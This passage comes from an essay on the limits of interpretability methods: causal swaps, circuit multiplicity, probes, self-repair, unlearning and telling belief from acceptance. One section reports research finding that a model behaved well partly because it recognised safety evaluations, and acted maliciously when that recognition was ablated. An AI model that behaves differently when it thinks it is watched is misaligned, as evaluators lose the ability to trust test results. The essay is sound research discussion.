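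The team chose the word directions for their average effect on words, so their effect on what the model reports is unsurprising. The results on counting legs and planning rhymes are stronger evidence, because there the swapped word was not the one the model was about to produce.

### Removing the recognition of a test

A model may behave well in a safety test because it recognises the test, so developers have a practical reason to intervene on what it takes its situation to be. Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the activations during some evaluations, even when the model did not write them. When they ablated these representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it had not before.

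The claim under test is that the model behaves well partly because it recognises the evaluation. If so, it should behave worse after the ablation, and also in real situations that do not look like tests. Developers care most about those real situations but would rather not wait to see how the model behaves in them, so they use the ablation as a substitute.

The intervention is imperfect because Woodward requires that an intervention disturb nothing else, and removing part of the activations might damage the model's judgement in general. In another experiment, the team removed the ten most active word directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to produce. Doing this over a wide range of layers reduced Sonnet 4.5's success on questions with an unspoken step to nearly zero, but hardly changed its scores on sentiment classification and multiple-choice exams. A model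 could therefore remain fluent and seem unharmed while losing some of the reasoning that keeps its conduct acceptable.

A good control is to make a random change of the same size and see whether behaviour also gets worse. Gurnee and colleagues used such controls when they studied how models describe experiences. Removing the word directions made the descriptions much more mechanical, whereas random changes of equal size had little effect. Even with this control, removing "fictional" may leave the model without a settled belief about whether the situation is real, rather than with the belief that it is real.

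Training can provide a better comparison for ablation tests. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its conduct also improved when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its activations. Ablating what the training had added removed most of the improvement. General damage to the network is a less likely explanation for that loss, because the ablation mostly undid a known change.

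### A swap that works for the wrong reason

An intervention can produce the predicted output and still mislead researchers about how the network normally works. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described how this can happen when researchers patch a direction that combines several units.

Suppose a layer contains two numbers, a and b. The number a is 1 for valid conclusions and −1 for invalid ones, but no later layer uses it. Later layers do use b, but it is always 0 in normal operation. A researcher looks for a direction that represents validity and picks the one that weights a and b equally. The researcher then takes an invalid conclusion, with activations (−1, 0), and replaces its component along this direction with that of a valid conclusion, with activations (1, 0). This adds 1 to both numbers, giving (0, 1). Because b is now 1, the output changes, even though the network normally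 makes no use of the difference between valid and invalid conclusions.

Changing the activations along this direction changes the network's output, but the network doesn't use the direction to judge validity. In 2024, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues defended their own patching method against this criticism, partly on the grounds that its explanations still allow researchers to predict and control outputs. That is a good defence of the claim that changing the activations changes the output, which is enough for some engineering purposes, but a claim about what the network believes requires evidence that the network uses the direction to judge validity.

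### Eighty-five circuits in one small network

Even without such illusions, several explanations can pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for every explanation of a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether only the first input is true or only the second is.

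The team first searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logical operation, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that responded correctly to every swap. They found 159 such places, including at least one for each algorithm.

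As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, although the team examined only the sparser circuits. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of interpretations but still left more than one. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

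These counts are less alarming than they look, because many of the explanations are compatible. Each of the 85 circuits can be sufficient for XOR, just as either of two engines may be enough to keep a plane in the air. The explanations conflict only if someone adds that a particular circuit is the one the network uses.

Some of the different interpretations of a unit may also be partial descriptions of the same thing. Suppose a unit adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. The unit computes a sum, but the method requires a two-valued description of every unit, so two of the three values must be grouped together. Grouping 1 with 2 gives "or", while grouping 1 with 0 gives "and". Not all conflicts between interpretations can be explained this way, because two algorithms that use different intermediate steps in different places give incompatible descriptions of what happens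 in the network.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues proved that the problem is much worse if alignment maps can take any form. Their theorem says that any algorithm for a task then passes the swapping test perfectly on any network that solves the task. It makes four other assumptions:

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can;
- different inputs always give different activations at every layer;
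- at every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and units to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

This is possible roughly because the assumptions guarantee that every input produces distinct activations. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore work out from the activations which input the network received, and so what value v would have in the algorithm. The assumptions also guarantee that some activations lead to whatever output the algorithm predicts, so the map can choose those after a swap. The test can then succeed because the map computes v, even if the network doesn't.

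In practice, maps can also fit networks that do not solve the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Their algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, the algorithm reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. In the largest model they tested, with 410 million weights, flexible maps gave nearly perfect scores throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The scores of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's ability.

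This appears to favour linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot formally justify the preference, and networks do not have to store information linearly. In the Othello network, how well linear probes worked depended on the choice of variable. Li's team needed non-linear probes to read accurately whether a tile was black or white. Later in 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes worked well for reading whether a tile belonged to the player about to move.

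Let m be 1 if the tile belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let p be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The tile is black when m × p is 1, but no weighted sum of m and p gives their product, so a linear map from m and p can't give the tile's colour. A researcher who looked only for linear maps to black and white would have underestimated what the network represented.

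Another check is to test a map on cases it was not fitted to. Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible maps on sentences with new names, and the scores were low, as we would expect if the maps had memorised facts about particular names.

The theorem does show that one kind of interpretability claim has very little content. If any map is allowed, the claim that some map aligns a network with a given algorithm is true of every network that meets the theorem's assumptions, so it does not distinguish between them. This problem is unrelated to whether the claim predicts behaviour. The claim that a linear map fitted on some names also works on others has much more content, because a network could easily fail to satisfy it.

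### Random networks and different analysts

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares such results with a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. In a standard analysis, parts of its brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions. With so many measurements, some were bound to match by chance, and the analysis had not corrected for this.

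The paper gives a similar example in which a probe on a language model with random weights predicts better than chance whether sentences from film reviews are positive. But it argues that correcting for chance will not solve the deeper problem, which is that the evidence often does not determine a unique explanation. It defines an explanation's error as

L(e) = average over q of D(answer of the network to q, answer of e to q)

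Here q is a question about the network, such as what it would output after a given swap, and D measures how far apart the two answers are. The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest error, perhaps ignoring differences of notation. In the card task, the matching and copying methods both have zero error when the questions cover only ordinary inputs, but their errors differ once the questions include the second swap.

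*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measures how much the choice of analysis affects the conclusion. EU law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the systems' general logic, and Mahale asks whether two competent analysts would file compatible accounts. The study examined how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, using 15,840 combinations of settings. These settings included how components were removed and how success was measured, and every option came from published work. A fixed program turned each resulting circuit into a statement about its size and the layers that mattered most.

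Only 7,561 combinations produced a circuit. Among these, 73.2% of pairs led to different statements. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the analyses, described a large circuit mainly in the early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, described a small circuit mainly in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, which depends on a threshold in the analysis. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and looked only at their layers, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed. The figure for random circuits was about 38%, so the analyses agreed more often than chance would predict. Mahale notes that the study covers one model and one task, and that larger models might give different results.

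### Narrowing down the explanations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends restricting the form of explanations when many fit because they are too flexible. When many fit because the network has several sufficient pathways, it recommends asking more questions, especially about carefully chosen interventions. If at least one candidate answers every question correctly, more questions can only reduce the number of candidates that remain.

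It also recommends running the same analysis on networks with random weights. If a trained network scores higher than all of 20 random ones, the probability of this happening by chance is at most 1 in 21, or just under 5%. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps would fail this check because they already score 100% on random networks, so a trained network can't score higher.

Simplicity is a limited guide to choosing between explanations. Méloux and colleagues doubt that we should dismiss an entirely different explanation just because it involves one more unit, and two equally simple explanations may be mirror images of each other. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that fits instead of picking one. Under Mahale's stricter proposal, an analyst would list the defensible ways of doing the analysis and report a claim only if a large majority of them,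 such as 80 or 95%, supported it.

Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so, but finding out which algorithm the network implements requires evidence that favours that algorithm over its rivals.

### Content without support

Explanations can conflict only if each has content, so these results don't show that the claims are empty or that there is no fact about which explanation is right. After the first swap in the card task, a researcher who says that the network stores v has made a definite claim with too little evidence, since the copying method predicts the same answer. The second swap could show that the claim is wrong, which would be impossible if the claim did not already have content.

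Some rival explanations may predict the same result for every possible intervention. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which seem to describe different things but make the same predictions. By the comparative rule, no investigation could change the odds between such explanations, and it may be best to treat them as two ways of describing the same network. But researchers need to show in each case that the predictions match for every possible intervention, and a few experiments that fail to separate two explanations are not enough.

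A network with random weights can pass a swapping test perfectly, so correctly predicting a network's output is not enough to support a claim about what is inside it. Researchers also have to show that the prediction would probably have failed if the claim were false.

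## Mechanistic claims that make no difference to any output

In a network with only one or two units, we can work out the result of every probe, intervention and training step by hand. So we can easily find claims that we are certain are true of the mechanism but that make no difference to any output.

### Four ways to rebuild a one-unit network

Many neural networks consist of units that compute relu(z), which is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each unit multiplies its input by an input weight, may add a constant, and applies relu to get its activation. The network then multiplies every activation by an output weight and adds up the results. The plain network has one unit with both weights set to 1, so it computes relu(x). Four changes leave its output the same for every x:

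- Reordering needs at least two units, so we start from (2/3)·relu(x) + relu(x/3), which also equals relu(x), and list the units in the opposite order.
- Rescaling doubles the unit's input weight and halves its output weight, giving 0.5·relu(2x).
- An idle unit computes relu(x − 1) but has an output weight of 0.
- A cancelling pair consists of two units that both compute relu(x − 1), with output weights of +1 and −1.

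At x = 3, all these networks output 3. Suppose the correct answer is 2, so the error is 3 − 2 = 1. In one step of training, each output weight falls by the product of the learning rate, the error and the unit's activation. The idle unit's activation is 2, so with a learning rate of 0.1, its output weight goes from 0 to −0.2. For simplicity, the table assumes that training changes only the output weights.

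| Network at x = 3 | Activations a probe reads | Output after removing each unit in turn | Output after one training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Two units | 3, 1 | 1, 2 | 2.0 |
| Two units, reordered | 1, 3 | 2, 1 | 2.0 |
| Rescaled | 6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| With an idle unit | 3, 2 | 0, 3 | 1.7 |
| With a cancelling pair | 3, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 5 | 1.3 |

The cancelling pair is a small version of network A's verdict. Removing the unit with output weight +1 changes the output from 3 to 1, because the other unit still subtracts 2. Removing the idle unit doesn't change the output, but that unit does affect training. One training step lowers the output by 0.1 times the sum of the squared activations, so the idle unit, with an activation of 2, lowers it by an extra 0.4. This effect can't be predicted from the output before training, because the idle unit's activation is multiplied by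 a weight of 0.

A linear probe can read how far x is above 1 when applied to the idle unit but not when applied to the plain network, even though the plain network's activation also determines that value. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out more generally that a deterministic network's activations cannot contain information that its complete input lacks. A probe shows how the network has organised the information in that input.

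Rescaling changes how the network learns, so it is more than a change of notation, such as measuring in centimetres instead of inches. A probe fitted to the plain network works on the rescaled one if its reading is halved, and removing the unit gives 0 in both. But one training step takes the plain network's output to 2.1, close to the correct answer, and the rescaled network's to −0.6. *Path-SGD* (2015) gives an example of two networks that differ only in scale and compute very different functions after a single update. It proposes a training method that scale does not affect.

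Only reordering the units makes no difference anywhere in the network. If we renumber them, reading or removing a unit in one version has exactly the same effect as reading or removing its counterpart in the other. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) proves that this remains true throughout ordinary training, provided both versions receive the same examples in the same batches. Even a claim about the order is testable, since someone could open the file and check which unit comes first, but the order doesn't affect how the network works.

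### How much the outputs leave open

Some mathematicians call two settings of a network's weights "observationally equivalent" when they give the same outputs, and *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks* (2024) uses the term this way. Only outputs count as observations under this definition, so the term applies to all the networks in the table.

*Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) reports an earlier proof that, under certain conditions, one can work out a network's weights from the function it computes, except for the order and scale of its units. If two networks of the same design meet those conditions and behave identically on every input, they can differ only in that order and scale. The third step of the four-step argument would then give us only pairs that differ in these ways. Networks with idle units or cancelling pairs do not meet the conditions,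 because one cannot work out what those units compute from the networks' outputs.

Extra units allow much larger differences. Researchers often compare two networks, or a network and a brain, by checking which inputs produce similar activity in each. One measure of similarity multiplies the activations for two inputs unit by unit and adds up the products. For the inputs 2 and 3, the plain network gives 2 × 3 = 6. The idle unit has activations of 1 and 2 for these inputs, so including it adds 1 × 2 and raises the total to 8.

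*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) examines how far such changes can go in networks with one hidden layer. It proves that all weight changes in a broad class that preserves every output affect the activations by adding, duplicating or rescaling what units compute. A researcher could choose the extra units so that the network's pattern of similarities matches almost any other pattern, including one from a brain. For ten typical images, 44 units beyond the minimum are enough to bring the correlation between the two patterns as close to 1 or −1 as the researcher likes.

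Two networks can therefore have almost unrelated patterns of similarity even though they compute the same function. In one of the team's examples, networks that compute different functions also have highly correlated patterns. This is a good reason not to infer that two networks have the same beliefs just because the same statements produce similar activity in both.

Theiss and colleagues also found that the ambiguity disappears when a network has the smallest possible sum of squared weights for its function. Such a network has no unnecessary activity, and each feature contributes to the pattern of similarities in proportion to its contribution to the output. In the relu example, the sum is 2 for the plain network, 4.25 for the rescaled one, 4 with the idle unit and 8 with the cancelling pair, counting the constants as weights. Developers often penalise large weights during training, which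 pushes a network towards this minimum. But training may stop well before reaching it, so we cannot assume that a real network has no idle parts.

### Information that no later part uses

The idle unit is the simplest case of information that a probe can decode but the network does not use. *Before the Choice* credits two papers from 2021 with establishing this distinction between decodable and used information for language. Ravichander and colleagues showed that probes can detect properties with high accuracy even when a model does not need them for its task. Elazar and colleagues removed information to see whether behaviour depended on it.

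More recent experiments have found similar gaps in other kinds of network. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined a model that solves Sudoku, mazes and coloured-grid puzzles. Linear probes could read many relevant facts from its activations, such as the boundaries of objects in the grids. But removing the directions the probes found changed the solutions little, or about as much as removing random directions did.

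A probe can also rely on a mixture of information that the model uses and information that it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a larger set of features, only a few of them active at once. The paper ranked these features by how much they mattered to a probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's output was to them. Ablating features that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's output much more often than ablating the same number of features that mattered only to the probe. Many of the features the probe relied on therefore did little to produce the behaviour.

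*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches between what a probe can read from activations and whether those activations affect the output. The networks counted objects in images. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the positions that showed the objects, but replacing the activations there did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at those positions did change the answer, although a probe could read little about the count there.

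These experiments seldom show that the information makes no difference to any output. The Sudoku model might have stored the same fact in several places, so that removing one copy had no effect. A fact that does not affect the solution of one puzzle could also matter on an input that nobody tried. The final layer of the counting networks is a more convincing case if the network takes its answer from a different position, because the activations at the objects then have no route to that answer.

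Information that never changes a model's choice can still show in its scores, as it did in Qwen3-0.6B. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a minimal example in which one option always scores 0 and the other scores −2 or −1, depending on which option is correct.

### Parts that act only after damage

A network can also contain a part that does nothing until another part fails. Let h = relu(x), and add a unit in a second layer that computes relu(x − h):

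output = h + relu(x − h)

If x is positive, h equals x, so the second unit gets 0 and its activation is 0. If x is negative, h is 0 and the second unit gets a negative number, so its activation is again 0. A probe on the second unit would read 0 for every input. But if a researcher sets h to 0, the second unit computes relu(x) and the output stays the same.

Removing either unit alone doesn't change the output, so someone who tests them one at a time might conclude that neither contributes to it. Removing both reduces the output to 0. The claim that the second unit is a backup for the first is true and predicts these results precisely, although the backup makes no difference to any output of the undamaged network.

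Language models show a similar but less exact effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed individual attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, and found that another layer often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that disables random units during training and so encourages a model to develop spare ones.

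*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair on a million tokens of text in Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights. Removing an attention head, one of several that work in parallel in a layer, often made later parts of the model contribute more. The paper found the same thing in models of other sizes and families. The repair was imperfect, so the output usually still changed somewhat.

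Parts of a network that compensate for a removed part can also affect ordinary outputs. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied sentences like the one in which Kristi gives Juana a mango, where certain heads in GPT-2 small copy the right name to the output. When researchers removed these heads, some backup heads began to copy the name more strongly. Other heads had already been lowering the name's score, and they now lowered it less because there was less to counteract. Two of these score-lowering heads accounted for 39% of the repair. Calling them backups would be misleading, because the repair is partly a side effect of what they normally do to the output.

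### Knowledge that returns with further training

In unlearning, developers try to make a model forget something, such as private information or dangerous instructions, without retraining it from scratch. If the model then gives no sign of the knowledge, it may have lost that knowledge or may only have stopped expressing it.

In the relu example, we can make the plain network "forget" by setting its output weight to 0. It then outputs 0 for every x, as does a network with no units at all. If we then train both on one example, x = 3 with a correct answer of 1, at the same learning rate as before, the first network's output weight rises to 0.3. It now outputs 0.9 at x = 3 and 0.6 at x = 2, an input it was not trained on. The network without units has no output weight to adjust, so it still outputs 0. Recovering more than the training example contained is a sign that the first network had kept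 something when its output weight was set to 0.

Researchers look for the same sign in language models. According to *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), Deeb and Roger showed in 2024 that training a model on some of the facts it was supposed to have forgotten can bring back others. Hu and colleagues restored forgotten answers with training data that contained none of them, an effect called benign relearning. They suggested that unlearning may hide knowledge instead of deleting it.

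*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined how such a recovery happens in networks that represent logical clauses. Training a network on unrelated clauses could bring back a clause that had been erased. During this training, the weights consistently moved along the same line as during erasure, which fits a reversal of the erasure better than a random disturbance that happened to restore the clause.

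How easily a model regains knowledge may depend on how thorough the unlearning was. In *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025), image generators quickly regained an erased concept from a few pictures. The same method worked much less well when unlearning had replaced the concept more deeply.

Recovery alone does not prove that the knowledge was still there, because the model might have learned it again. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) explains that the proper comparison is with a model trained from scratch without the forgotten material. Ideally, harmless training would not produce the knowledge in that model.

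Even a model retrained without the forgotten data can show some recovery. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) includes an image classifier retrained without one of its ten classes, which never identified an image of the missing class correctly. After the paper's relearning method was applied, its accuracy on that class averaged about 33%, ranging from 12% to 54% depending on which class was left out. If an unlearned classifier reached 35% under the same treatment, most of its recovery would not be evidence of stored knowledge. *When Forgotten Facts Return* also found some recovery in a retrained model that stores facts as a network of linked items.

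*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that additional training produces a new model, so it does not directly test the original. The paper therefore tried to recover forgotten knowledge by changing only the prompt, emphasising the words that unlearning had taught the model to neglect. This recovered about twice as much as randomly sampling the model's answers. So at least some of the knowledge that seemed to have gone still affected the model's complete behaviour.

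### One picture from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a vivid example of different mechanisms producing the same outputs. Each network in the paper draws a single picture. It takes a point's position and distance from the centre as input, and outputs the colour at that point. The whole picture is therefore a record of the network's behaviour, and each unit's activations also form a picture that a researcher can look at.

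One set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose the most interesting, and the site made random changes to the networks behind the chosen pictures to produce the next generation. The networks began small and could gain units and connections. Visitors had no fixed target, but over many generations they found pictures that resembled a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

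Kumar and colleagues then converted each network into a standard layered form that performed the same computation. They took a second network with the same layout, started it from random weights, and trained it for 100,000 steps to reproduce the picture on a grid of 256 by 256 points. The copies look identical to the originals, but the match covers only the grid points, and the networks could differ slightly between those points.

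The bred skull network had left-right symmetry from its early layers onward, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained copy built the two halves from irregular patterns, and the image became symmetrical only at the output. The paper calls the copy's organisation "fractured" because it represents one regularity in several separate pieces, and "entangled" because changing one feature also disturbs others.

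Two networks can give the same output for every input and still respond differently when someone changes a weight. Suppose one network computes |x|, the distance from zero, and multiplies it by 2. Another computes 2·relu(x) + 2·relu(−x), which handles positive and negative inputs separately. Both output 6 at x = 3 and at x = −3. If we change the 2 in the first network to a 3, it outputs 9 at both points. If we change only the first 2 in the second network to a 3, it outputs 9 at x = 3 but still outputs 6 at x = −3.

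The team varied single weights in the real networks in the same way. In the bred networks, one weight opened the skull's mouth, another made it wink and a third swung the apple's stem. In the trained skull network, every weight produced meaningless distortions, and in the trained apple network, a weight that changed the apple's size also altered its stem. The team published only some of the pictures but released the complete set of results.

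One objection is that the trained network might be just as orderly if we looked at combinations of units instead of single units. The team recombined the units in a standard way and found only slightly more order. Changing the weights in random directions also preserved the symmetry of the bred skull but damaged that of the copy. Networks made only of relu units gave similar results. Some of their inner pictures contained fine, irregular patterns that cancelled out before the output, much like the cancelling pair.

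The cause of the difference is less clear. Breeding and gradient descent differ in many ways, including the order in which the network acquires features. An earlier study suggests that gradient descent is not the only cause. When an evolutionary program tried to reproduce a Picbreeder picture without people choosing along the way, it produced networks with many more units and connections than the originals.

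Kumar and colleagues conjecture that larger models, including language models, may be fractured too, and that this may limit their creativity and their ability to learn. Their evidence includes GPT-3, which added up pencils and pens correctly in three out of three attempts but got the same sum wrong all three times when it was about chickens and ducks. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody knows whether its separate ways of adding had merged or it had learned to cover more cases separately. Training on many pictures instead of one might also produce a more unified network, but they leave that experiment to others.

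### Which of these facts could be about beliefs or goals

Kumar and colleagues say that the bred network "does know" that its skull is symmetrical, and that the trained copy does not. The difference they found is real, and *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes it well as equivalence under observation without equivalence under intervention. But the bred network cannot use the symmetry for anything else, such as inferring what the left eye looks like from the right or drawing another face. A researcher has to change a weight to reveal the regularity. It would be safer to say that one mechanism produces both halves of the skull.

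The same caution applies to the order and scale of units. Order is irrelevant to belief on any plausible theory. Scale affects how quickly training changes a network, but this shouldn't be taken as a sign of how firmly the network holds a belief. A developer could achieve a similar effect by changing the learning rate, and nobody would say that this made the network's beliefs firmer.

An idle unit cannot guide action or affect any other inner state, so it does not play the role of a belief in its network. A Lewisian could still count it as a belief if the same kind of state played that role in other members of the network's population. The cancelling pair is harder to judge. If the rest of the network used the signal before it was cancelled, perhaps to revise other states or make inferences, a functionalist could reasonably call the signal a belief that never reaches the output. In the ReLU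 network nothing else uses the signal, so the true claim is only about what two units compute.

A network with backup parts can get the same result even when someone interferes, but this alone doesn't show that it is pursuing a goal. An agent with a goal switches to other means because it expects them to work. The backup unit in the relu example responds only to the absence of another number, as a spare generator starts when the power fails. To show that a language model's compensation reflects a goal, researchers would need evidence that the compensation depends on what the model takes to be true.

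Knowledge that returns with training comes closer to a belief. Suppose a woman spoke Spanish as a child and can no longer understand a word of it, but relearns it in a few weeks. We would say that she had retained something of her Spanish, but not that she had believed all along that "perro" means "dog". Similarly, if a model recovers a fact only after further training, we can accurately say that it had kept information that makes the fact easy to relearn. A developer needs to know this before releasing the weights to people who might train the model further.

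Perhaps the best candidate for a difference in goals that doesn't affect outputs is whether a model's behaviour has a single source. Imagine two language models that give honest answers to every possible input. In one, a single representation of honesty guides the answers on every subject, while the other has a separate rule for each subject. We make a similar distinction between someone who cares about honesty and someone who has learned a long list of occasions to tell the truth. If further training weakened the first model's honesty about medicine, its honesty about money would probably weaken too, whereas the second model's might not. No experiment has found such a pair, but a functionalist could still call this a difference in goals and say in advance what evidence would reveal it.

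## Whether interpretability research should start from behaviour

A researcher who wants to find out whether a model's honesty has one source or many could start by looking for a representation of honesty inside the model, or by testing its answers across many subjects and situations. Philosophers disagree about which should come first. Most of their disagreement is about how to find out whether claims about inner states are true, though it can sound like a dispute about whether such claims mean anything.

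### A log of a system's attitudes

Inner evidence is central to a programme Chalmers calls propositional interpretability, which aims to explain AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes. These are states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. The programme requires more than knowing which concepts are active, because a network in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

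The long-term aim is what Chalmers calls thought logging, in which a second system would use facts about a network to list the network's attitudes over time. A short log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of moving it there, then the move. A complete log could be endless, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers therefore suggests listing only the attitudes active at the time, or the most important ones.

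The log includes the network's weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and relevant facts about its surroundings. The surroundings matter because, on the most popular theories, they help determine what a thought is about. Two people could have the same inner states but think about different liquids if one grew up with water and the other grew up on a planet where the rivers contain something that only looks and tastes like water.

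According to Chalmers, most theories of what an inner state represents appeal to information, to use or to both. Information depends on what causes the state, and use depends on what the state causes. Behaviour is one of those effects, so it has a place in his programme. He also thinks it is plausibly part of what "belief" and "desire" mean that a system tends to do what it believes will bring about what it desires. Like the functionalist definitions, this claim does not require every belief to change some output.

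One of his examples shows why varied behavioural tests are useful even to someone who studies a network's internals. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues found activations in the language model GPT-J that were important for its answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. After they edited the model to answer "Rome", it also advised people to go to Rome to see the tower. But when others gave an edited model the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower", so the edit had changed less than a person's change of mind would.

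### The method that Friedman and Duede criticise

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, start from practical questions, such as how to steer language models, when to trust them and what, if anything, people owe them. They think many researchers approach these questions by first looking for beliefs, desires and intentions inside the network, using a method with four steps:

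1. List the features that make a state a belief, a desire or an intention.
2. Find a candidate state inside the network.
3. Check the candidate against each list.
4. If it has all the features on exactly one list, conclude that it is that kind of state.

For belief, the list might be Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards. Friedman and Duede object that a candidate can pass such a check and still be something else, and that researchers will discover this only by observing the system in varied situations.

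A dispute about intentions shows the difficulty. The philosopher Iwan Williams examined evidence about how a model plans the last word of a rhyming line. Intentions normally commit an agent to one plan, but a model that had chosen "hat" also tended to keep its line compatible with "cat". Williams concluded that if the model has intentions, they differ from ours. Friedman and Duede reply that people often leave a fallback open while carrying out a plan. Someone who intends to catch a train, for example, may book a hotel that is also near the bus station. Researchers could test whether the model has a weak commitment or a sensible fallback by making "hat" unavailable, or by penalising the model for keeping "cat" open. Both descriptions of the model are meaningful, so this objection concerns the evidence for them.

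Friedman and Duede also draw on a 2017 paper by the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues, who argued that studying neurons cannot replace studying what animals do. One of their examples is the weakly electric fish, which finds objects in the dark by producing an electric field. When two fish meet, each changes its field to avoid interfering with the other's. Researchers had studied this response by applying electrical signals across the whole fish. After observing fish catching prey, they realised that such broad signals are mainly communication between fish, while prey produces much narrower ones. They then applied narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

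This is a good reason to use behaviour to choose experiments. The AuditBench results suggest the same for language models, since gathering varied outputs helped the auditor more than tools that worked on activations did. But the fish had the filtering mechanism before anyone watched them hunt, so someone who had guessed it was there would have made a true claim, though with little evidence.

### Telling belief from acceptance

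Friedman and Duede's main worry about probes is that a state could meet the usual standards for belief and be only acceptance. The philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished the two in 1992. To accept a statement is to treat it as true for the purpose at hand, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer preparing a defence, for example, may accept that the client is innocent while privately doubting it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same from one purpose to another, while acceptance can depend on what is at stake. Friedman and Duede argue that either could meet the usual standards, because both can affect what a system says, fit together coherently and occur across many topics.

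Suppose a language model is helping a restaurant owner design a menu and writes "no peanuts" next to a sauce. It would write the same words whether it believed this or only accepted it so that work on the layout could continue.

Raising the stakes by saying that a guest has a peanut allergy can be a misleading test of what a model believes, because it can change the model's behaviour without changing its belief. Suppose the model believes with 98% probability that the sauce contains no peanuts, and it loses 1 point for checking the label. If it would lose 10 points for a mistake on the draft, the expected loss from not checking is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 points, so checking isn't worthwhile. If a mistake could harm a guest and the model would lose 1,000 points for it, the expected loss at the same 98% confidence is 20 points, so the model should check.

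A better test changes the purpose of the task but keeps the penalty for a mistake the same. Suppose another model assigns a probability of only 70% to the sauce being free of peanuts, but accepts that it is while working on the layout. Its next task is to compile a list of ingredients, where it has no reason to assume the sauce is peanut-free. If a mistake loses 10 points in both tasks, the expected loss from not checking is 0.3 × 10 = 3 points, so this model will check the label for the list but not for the layout. The model that assigns a probability of 98% will not check for either.

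| What the tester changes | Model that believes there are no peanuts | Model that only accepts it for the layout |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose, with the same evidence and cost of a mistake | Relies on the statement in both tasks | Relies on it for the layout, but checks for the list |
| The evidence, with the same purpose: the supplier says the recipe now includes peanuts | Stops relying on it in both tasks | May keep it as a placeholder in the layout |

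Both tests are worth doing, because a model might check for one task and not the other for a different reason. Friedman and Duede mention the view that a mind can be fragmented, so that different situations bring out different beliefs. A model with a fragmented mind might believe there are no peanuts only when it works on the layout. The supplier's message should change that belief, whereas a model that had merely accepted the statement could go on using it.

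These differences all appear in outputs, so a complete record of behaviour would distinguish belief from acceptance. The argument shows that a common kind of evidence is too weak to tell them apart. It does not support the requirement that claims about a network's goals or beliefs must predict behaviour to mean anything.

Could an inner measurement separate them without any outputs? Let e be +1 if the evidence favours a statement and −1 if it counts against it. Let c be +1 if the task calls for assuming the statement and −1 if it calls for assuming the opposite. Suppose a probe's reading is

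r = a·e + b·c

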